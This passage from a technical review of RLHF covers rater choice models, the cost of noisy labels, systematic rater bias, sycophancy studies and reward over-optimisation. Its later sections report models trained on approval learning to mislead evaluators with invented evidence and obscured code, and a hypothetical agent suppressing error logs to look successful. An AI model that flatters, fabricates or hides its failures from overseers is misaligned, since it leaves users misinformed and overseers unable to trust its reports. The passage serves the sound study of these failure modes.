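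*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a developer who assumes raters judge clips by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. The reward model then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Using the advantage as a reward would be harmless if the model learned it exactly, because always taking the best action would give the highest total. But adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how equally long clips compare, so the learned values may be off by a constant. If that constant is positive, the policy may get more reward by never finishing the task.

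The distinction between the two models largely disappears for a single chatbot reply. Knox and colleagues show that the models agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, as with two complete poems written for the same prompt. The models can differ when a rater compares the first ten minutes of two programming sessions, because the rater may also consider how easily each could be finished from there.

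### Training raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. They taught participants the rewards in the delivery game, then encouraged some to judge by summed reward and others by regret.

| Method | People per group | Moved towards summed reward? | Moved towards regret? |
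|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's sum or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then comparing clips of the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then comparing clips of a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The first method only tests the principle, since a developer who already knew the rewards wouldn't need raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people out. Untrained participants also already judged largely by regret, which left less room for change.

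For the rewording, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They intended this question to focus people on the clip's rewards and final position, including any luck, but its only significant effect was to move answers towards regret.

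Answers that fit the assumed model better didn't always produce a better reward model. People trained to judge by summed reward did so, but their answers led to worse policies than untrained people's answers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that summed reward may not identify the true reward function. The practical tests also involved few people. The statistical tests treated each answer as a separate unit, though each trained participant gave about 50, so the significance levels overstate the evidence that the methods would work on other people.

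### What raters expect the agent to do next

Regret is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters judge by what they believe the agent can do. A fast road along a cliff edge is the better route for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects mistakes would prefer the slower road inland. If she overestimates the agent, her comparisons may teach it to take a route it can't drive safely.

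Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the policy can lose in a simplified setting, where raters make no random errors and the policy follows every comparison. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, compared with the belief that would produce the best trained policy, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the policy could lose up to 100 points from an error of one point.

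They also trained simulated agents to cross a small grid with cliffs. Each agent acted randomly at a fixed rate, and simulated raters held a belief about that rate, which could be wrong. An agent that never acted randomly earned 7.9 points on average when raters knew this, and 1.7 when they believed it acted randomly 30% of the time. Agents did best when raters had the correct belief at three of the four rates, but the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time did better when raters believed it never did (3.1 points against 1.5).

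Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs of this kind affect people's real answers. Participants first watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, a video of one crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious drive. After the researchers removed inattentive participants and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers participants marked as extremely confident.

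Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them clips of the latest policy between rounds of comparisons. They didn't train a car on the participants' answers, so it is unknown whether either step would improve its driving.

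## How much does random error harm the trained model?

Random errors don't teach the reward model to like bad poems, but they shrink the gaps it learns and make those gaps harder to measure. A flip rate of ε changes the share of answers that favour the better of two poems from p to

(1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 90% and the flip rate ε is 20%, the better poem wins 74% of the time, and the gap that a Bradley–Terry model fits falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The table shows the effect of other flip rates on the same pair. Its last column is for a different pair, whose poems are nearly equal in quality.

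| Flip rate ε | Better poem wins | Fitted gap | Ideal policy multiplies its odds by (β = 1) | Labels needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | 9 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 | 2.8× |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 1.4 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 1.2 | 100× |

At any flip rate below 50%, the better poem still wins more comparisons than it loses, so training still pushes the policy towards it, but less strongly.

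Random error shrinks the score gaps between close pairs to about 1 − 2ε of their size. If ε is 20% and all the gaps are small, the scores shrink to about 60% of their size, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as raising β from 1 to 1.67. A developer who tunes β by looking at the results may correct for this without noticing. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. With ε at 20%, the fitted gap between two directly compared outputs can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4, even if one of them is gibberish. As with lapses, this uneven shrinkage can put outputs in the wrong order if raters never compared them directly.

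### The cost in labels

Suppose 55% of answers favour the better of two similar poems. With 400 answers, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the 5-point lead over an even split is two standard errors. A flip rate of 40% cuts the lead to 1 point. To make that lead equally clear, the standard error has to fall to 0.5 points, which takes 10,000 answers. In general, flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, and the standard error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so the number of labels needed grows as

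1 / (1 − 2ε)²

Flips multiply the number of labels needed by a larger factor when a pair is easy to judge. If raters would choose the better poem 90% of the time without flips, a 20% flip rate multiplies the labels needed by about 6 instead of 2.8, though such a pair needs few labels to begin with.

If the developer doesn't collect the extra labels, the reward model will score some outputs too high and others too low, and training favours the ones it scores too high. Suppose the true scores of a policy's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs will appear to be 3.5 points above average but will really be 1.8 points above. A perfect reward model would have picked one 2.5 points above average. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise argues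 that reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors instead of suppressing them.

### A controlled test on language models

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how a trained policy gets worse as the error rate rises. The policy, a language model with 770 million parameters, either summarised Reddit posts or replied to a user in a dialogue. A reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the standard of quality. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight outputs, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. Simulated raters compared the outputs in each pair, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on those comparisons. They then used the reward model to measure how often the trained policy's output beat the starting model's.

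The simulated raters made errors in three ways:

- **Random:** the rater gives the wrong answer at a constant rate, whatever the pair.
- **Stochastic:** the rater follows the logistic curve σ(kΔ), so most errors fall on close pairs.
- **Gaussian:** the rater adds normal noise to each output's score and picks the higher total, as in Thurstone's model.

Gao and colleagues adjusted each rater to reach the same overall error rates, from 5% to 50%. For the summaries, the logistic rater had a 20% error rate when k was about 1.1, and a 45% error rate when k was 0.125.

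Below an error rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, where the policy beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the answers carry no information, the policy won less than half the time, so training made the model slightly worse.

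The label-cost formula may explain why the decline speeds up. With a fixed number of comparisons, an error rate of 10% leaves the equivalent of 64% of them, 30% leaves 16%, and 45% leaves 1%. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns, so a policy trained on plenty of comparisons can lose a third of them with little harm, but losing nearly all of them does much more.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between the three kinds of error at the same rate. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't reduce the harm, but filtering out uncertain pairs reduced it for two of the three kinds (see the discussion of corrections).

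These results come from one training method and one family of small models, and no people took part. A test at one setting can also miss over-optimisation like that produced by random flips in AlpacaFarm.

Wrong labels also harm training on automatically checked answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable drops in performance at error rates of 20–30%. At a 50% error rate, every improved algorithm tested did 3.1–7.3% worse than the standard algorithm did with clean data.

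### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Reward models seem to tolerate flipped labels better than policies do. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers described all four datasets as extremely tolerant of noise.

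Expressing a reward model's accuracy as a share of its best accuracy understates the harm from random error, because random guessing is right half the time. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of it. A model that kept 79% of its best accuracy would be right about 55% of the time, and would have lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, which is a small loss.

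Shen and colleagues also found that flips moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%, as expected from the arithmetic. Accuracy barely reflects this shift because it depends only on which output gets the higher score. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 18.3 to 8.6 percentage points, probably because the original reward model was overconfident. Shen and colleagues trained no policies, so their results don't show how much the smaller gaps between scores would affect one.

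*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them, which produces half as many wrong labels. It tested its reward model on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better output higher. The model scored 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were, 72% when three-quarters were and 53% when all were. Scores fell least on safety comparisons and more on reasoning and the harder chat comparisons.

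Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the gap directly, as the average difference between the chosen output's score and the rejected one's. Flipping 16% of the labels in an Anthropic dataset halved this gap in a reward model with 86 million parameters. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving it required flipping 33%. The formula predicts that a very small gap will halve at a flip rate of 25% and a gap of 2.2 at 19%, so both results are roughly consistent with it. Accuracy changed much less, falling by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%.

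Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 outputs for each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The picks improved less as more labels were flipped, and at 50% they didn't improve at all. Even so, the reward model trained with 50% of labels flipped gave its own picks higher scores when it had more outputs to choose from. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.39 with output length, up from 0.16 with no added flips, so a reward model that had learned nothing about quality still tended to favour long outputs.

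Asking raters to explain their answers may not catch flipped labels. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot replies and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for a justification presented the rejected reply as the one the participant had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

### How many errors can training tolerate?

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved a guarantee for DPO and similar methods. In their setting, a language model chooses between two fixed answers to each prompt. It represents each prompt as a direction in d-dimensional space. The prompts form two clusters, each around its own direction, depending on which answer is right. The number γ measures how tight the clusters are.

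Suppose the clusters are far enough apart and training stops after a limited number of steps. With N comparisons, of which a random share ε are flipped, the guarantee holds if

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where C is a constant. With high probability, the trained model's error rate on new comparisons is then at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is another constant. The second formula doesn't contain ε. Below the threshold, more flips don't raise the limit on the error rate at all, and with enough data the threshold approaches 50%. Rearranging the first formula shows that N must grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithms, which is the rule derived above for a single close pair. Looser clusters also need more data. As ε gets close to 50%, the expected error rate climbs towards 50% in a roughly straight line.

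Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, using short statements that do or don't express a given attitude. In the model's representations, the cluster centres of statements that did and didn't express the attitude were 18.3 apart for a willingness to make certain trades, but only 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the well-separated statements, whether the training loss was DPO, IPO or SLiC. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated both kinds of statement better and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model did worse on both measures.

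The guarantee assumes that the right answer depends on which of two clearly separated clusters a prompt belongs to. Two goldfish poems are rarely so easy to tell apart, and a poem can be good or bad in many ways. The theory also covers only accuracy on comparisons, and a policy can do well on those without writing better poems. For a developer, the most useful result is probably that the tolerable error rate depends on the data and the model, so no single flip rate is safe everywhere.

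### When errors depend on the pair

Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of errors matters but their type doesn't. But Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found large differences between types of error in simulated robotics (*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). They flipped some of a perfect oracle's answers. Some flips were spread uniformly across pairs of clips. Others fell on pairs that looked alike, pairs in which the robot's joints used very different amounts of force, or pairs to which the reward model currently gave the closest scores.

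The table gives the final reward on three walking tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Which labels were flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Closest scores | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| HalfCheetah | Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | Closest scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Quadruped | Uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
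| Quadruped | Closest scores | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

Flipping the closest pairs severely reduced HalfCheetah's performance at error rates of 30% and 40%, but it harmed Walker somewhat less than uniform flips did at most rates. At a rate of 10%, the robot did worse with non-uniform errors than with uniform flips in 83% of cases across all the non-uniform types. That figure overstates how consistent the pattern is, because many of the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. On Quadruped, for example, a reward of 568 counts as worse than 575, although the standard deviations were 168 and 270.

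The two studies use different kinds of error on close pairs. Gao and colleagues' logistic rater is right only slightly more than half the time when two outputs are almost equal, so its answers on such pairs carry little information. Li and colleagues flipped the answers on all of the closest pairs, so the model was consistently trained on the wrong answer for those pairs. The flipped answers are closer to systematic error than to random error, because asking more raters would correct the logistic rater's errors but not the flipped answers.

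The studies also define "close" differently. Gao and colleagues call two outputs close if their true scores are similar. Li and colleagues used scores from the reward model being trained, which can rate two clips as equal because it hasn't yet learned what distinguishes them. Flipping those labels removes the information that would help it most. Wu found a similar effect for text, where flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact.

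Errors on pairs that are nearly alike seem to do less harm than errors spread evenly across all pairs. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the rater in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. The model was wrong on 46% of pairs, mostly when two images looked nearly the same, and the resulting policy scored −201. When every label had the same 46% chance of being flipped, the policy scored −2,237. However, a larger model with a 7% error rate led to a worse score than uniform flips at that rate (−158 against −22), and the researchers ran the larger models only once each.

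The training method may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Most of the robotics experiments used RIME, which is meant to detect and remove wrong labels but was designed for uniform flips, so it can miss errors that follow a pattern. The robots also learned from far fewer comparisons than language models usually do (1,000 for two of the tasks and 4,000 for the third), so they had less data to offset the errors. The smaller amount of data could also explain why a 10% error rate was enough to spoil training in B-Pref, while Gao and colleagues' policies got only slightly worse at that rate.

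### How many oracle labels is a human label worth?

Christiano and colleagues compared people with a perfect oracle, which allows a rough check on the formula for how many extra labels flips require. In the worst case on simulated robots, training took twice as many human answers as oracle answers. If flips were the only reason, the flip rate would be about 15%. On Atari games, human answers often did only as well as 40% fewer oracle answers. The same calculation gives a flip rate of 11% there, a little above the mistake rates that Ibarz and colleagues observed.

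Other factors probably contributed. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors working on the same run may have been inconsistent with each other, and that they labelled at an uneven rate, so too many labels came from the same stage of training. Each human result also came from a single run, while the oracle results were averages of three or five runs.

Training on human answers sometimes worked better than training on the oracle's. In the robot task Ant, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the driving game Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting program outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's real points. A human label can disagree with the official score and still help, so the number of disagreements isn't a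 measure of harm.

In some datasets, human labels disagree with the task's official reward more often than random error can explain. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy and attributes its method's limited performance on the two tasks to them. But random flips can't push the error rate above 50%. At 60%, reversing every label would make the dataset match the reward more often, which suggests that the raters were judging something other than the official reward.

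### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

If random error lowers the reward model's accuracy, cleaner labels should lead to a better policy. For best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one to use. For reinforcement learning it isn't, according to Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

Suppose a policy almost always writes one of two goldfish poems, and the reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51. It can rank every possible poem correctly and still give the policy almost no reason to change, because the scores of the poems it actually writes are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. They proved that the time needed to raise the average true score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

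(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a reward model with a thousandth of the variance raises this minimum time tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than a very inaccurate one.

The experiments trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a separate reward model as the source of true scores. One of the reward models used for training ranked all outputs perfectly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five were ordinary reward models, with accuracies of 59% to 66% on the language model's outputs and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the training prompts, the language model's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since one of the six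 was built to rank perfectly but produce slow improvement. With longer training, the inaccurate reward models lost some of their advantage, as the true score levelled off sooner or began to fall.

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between rewards, which lowers the reward variance. Putting reward models on the same scale before training, as Razin and colleagues did, can undo this if every gap shrank by the same proportion. Rescaling can't remove the errors that come from having too few good labels.

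A reward model's accuracy also has to be measured on the outputs of the policy being trained. The ordinary reward model that ranked existing UltraFeedback pairs best, at 76%, was the worst at ranking the policy's own outputs, at 59%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind did poorly at training policies.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which errors in the scores actually matter. In a simplified policy, each update raises an output's log-odds score in proportion to

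π(y) · (r(y) − average r)

where π(y) is how often the policy writes output y. An error on a poem the policy almost never writes has little effect. Nor does it usually matter if the reward model scores a bad poem 2 points too low, since training was pushing the policy away from it anyway.

Some errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent poem (score 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (score 0.8) 30% of the time, and bad ones (score −1) otherwise. The average score is −0.44. The push towards each poem is its probability times the amount its score exceeds the average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre poem and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. The policy soon writes the mediocre poem almost every time and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre poem −1, only the excellent poem gets a positive push, so the policy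 learns to write it without first settling on the mediocre one.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the language model's improvement, using both ordinary accuracy and versions that ignore errors likely to be harmless. The adjusted versions usually predicted improvement better, but no measure had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the true scores came from another reward model, not from people.

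*R-Align* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies trained on them. On one of these benchmarks, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%. Such a narrow range would give a weak correlation even if accuracy mattered a lot, so the result doesn't mean that a developer could replace a 75% reward model with a 60% one without harming the policy. A measure that also took account of the reward models' written reasoning correlated at 0.95 with policy quality on the same benchmark.

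*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better policy. The reward model's size was a better predictor. A policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

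## What happens when raters make the same mistakes?

Random rater errors shrink the differences between the scores a reward model gives to responses. When raters make the same mistake, the model can score the worse response higher, and collecting more labels then only increases its confidence in the wrong ranking.

Suppose a correct but hesitant answer to a medical question has a true score of 1.0, and a wrong but confident one has a true score of 0.3. The raters can't check the facts, and they value a confident tone as much as an extra point of quality. They therefore treat the wrong answer as if it scored 1.3 and choose it in σ(0.3) = 57% of comparisons. The reward model learns from these choices to score answers by true quality plus a bonus for confidence. If a policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong one by exp(0.3/0.1)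 = 20, so the policy gives it 95% of the time. Without the bonus, raters would have chosen the correct answer 67% of the time, and the same training would have cut the wrong answer to about 0.1%.

With 100 comparisons of these two answers, the correct one still has about a 5% chance of winning the majority by luck, and with 1,000 it has practically none. Majority votes reduce random error, but they make this error more common. A single rater picks the wrong answer 57% of the time, compared with 61% for a majority of three raters and 93% for a majority of 101.

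The usual checks don't reveal the problem, because they test the reward model on new comparisons made by raters who also prefer confident answers. A reward model that has learned the same preference predicts those comparisons as well as any model could.

The bonus does the most harm on questions the policy can't answer, where a confident guess now scores higher than an admission of doubt. On questions it can answer, a correct and confident answer would score 2.0, well above the wrong one, so training mostly teaches the policy to sound more confident.

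### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false claim the user has made. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

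To test whether human comparisons encourage this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters favoured truthful replies too.

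No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Under Bradley–Terry, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24, about a quarter of the bonus in the medical example. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.24 still multiplies a reply's odds by 11.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic replies, which endorsed the misconception, with replies that corrected it. To make the sycophantic replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers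 without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation, so they probably made mistakes more because they had trouble spotting falsehoods than because they wanted to hear their own views repeated.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with more data and reached a more cautious conclusion. Because agreeing with a user is often right, they separated valid claims from invalid ones. A language model graded how much each reply agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

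| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

They conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple view that raters teach models to flatter. But the largest number in the table is for Chatbot Arena users whose moral claims were invalid. The overall gaps also look small partly because the two replies often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the raters in HH-RLHF chose the reply that agreed more with the user 59% of the time, a slightly stronger preference than in the medical example.

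These gaps don't show that agreement caused the choice, since the more agreeable reply may also have been clearer or more useful. Sharma and colleagues used regression to try to separate such features, and they also found a preference for agreement in the same Anthropic data. Neither analysis shows how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from human comparisons, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these labels.

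### When does training amplify the preference?

A sycophantic tilt among raters doesn't guarantee a more sycophantic policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing with it. The ideal policy changes that probability by

p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

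Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies the starting model would write, m_correct is the same average over its correcting replies, and Z is the average over all its replies. Agreement increases if and only if m_agree is larger than m_correct.

With a strong KL penalty, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two kinds of reply. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can dominate the average of exp(r/β). Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 2, so correcting replies have the higher average score. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 1 lowers the share of agreeing replies to 44%. Training with β = 0.1 instead raises it above 99.99%, because nearly all the probability moves to the few agreeing replies that score 2.

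Shapira and colleagues then related the scores to the raters' choices. If raters follow the assumed link function, agreeing replies have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one are positive. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. For example, if they win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against an excellent tenth one, they win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative.

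To see how often real reward models meet the condition, they added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The model was explicitly told to agree when it wrote the agreeing replies, so they may differ from those a model would write unprompted.

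The condition helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results from Claude 2's reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy gave more flattering feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Best-of-n selection with the same reward model made a different language model repeat fewer of them. The effect depends on the available replies as well as the reward model. The policy was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

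Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is stronger when raters judge replies to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a false belief will tend to favour replies that agree with it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but the support is weak because the three datasets also differ in prompts, raters and instructions.

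Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions were written without mentioning sycophancy, but some rewarded agreement anyway. The researchers trained a small language model on scores from a judge that followed these instructions, and another on scores from a judge told to favour the opposite value. Across 20 values, models trained the first way agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, and models trained the second way did so on 36.9%. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after the first ten training steps to about 3 points. The researchers had searched for values likely to produce the effect, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions.

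### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval can make people worse at judging its outputs. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, a model of the same size wrote a short program.

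They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them. Because they had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

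Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
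| Questions: Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, approval rose while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors when judging the trained model, so the increase in average errors wasn't due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

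Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. Incorrect programs often passed all three to five of the tests that an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

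The short time limit probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small by current standards, and people judged single outputs instead of comparing two. The programming result depends on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate human checking, though it matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other. The Chatbot Arena result is the most worrying for developers, because that reward model was trained on ordinary human comparisons that nobody had chosen for being easy to exploit.

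### When raters see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had all the information they needed, but not enough time to use it. People who rate an AI agent, by contrast, may see only its final message or a log of its work. Raters who see the same log can then all make the same mistake, however careful they are.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this situation. Let J be a policy's true average score, and J_obs the average score that raters would give it from what they can see. Then

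J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the outcome, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Standard RLHF maximises J_obs.

Suppose training selects the policy with the highest J_obs, and this policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The paper calls a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation and a lower E⁻ overjustification. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

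Two hypothetical agents install software, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. One succeeds 80% of the time and leaves any error messages in the log. The other succeeds 70% of the time and suppresses the messages. Raters who take a clean log as a sign of success will score the first agent 0.8 on average and the second 1.0, so training favours the agent that hides its failures, a problem called deceptive inflation.

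In a hypothetical case of overjustification, one agent succeeds 90% of the time but leaves no log, so raters can't tell what happened and give it 0.5 each time. Another agent spends some of its effort documenting each step and succeeds only 80% of the time, but raters can see every success, so it averages 0.8. Training favours the second agent, even though it fails the user more often.

### Over-optimising the reward model

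The failures described so far would occur even if the reward model predicted raters' judgements perfectly. Real reward models also differ from raters, and a policy can exploit those differences too. The result is over-optimisation, in which people's approval rises and then falls, as Dubois and colleagues saw in AlpacaFarm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the first scaling laws for this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have taken too many labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. In each of 100,000 comparisons, they labelled the output with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, optimised policies against those models, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

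Let D be the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and d its square root. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-n selection: d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

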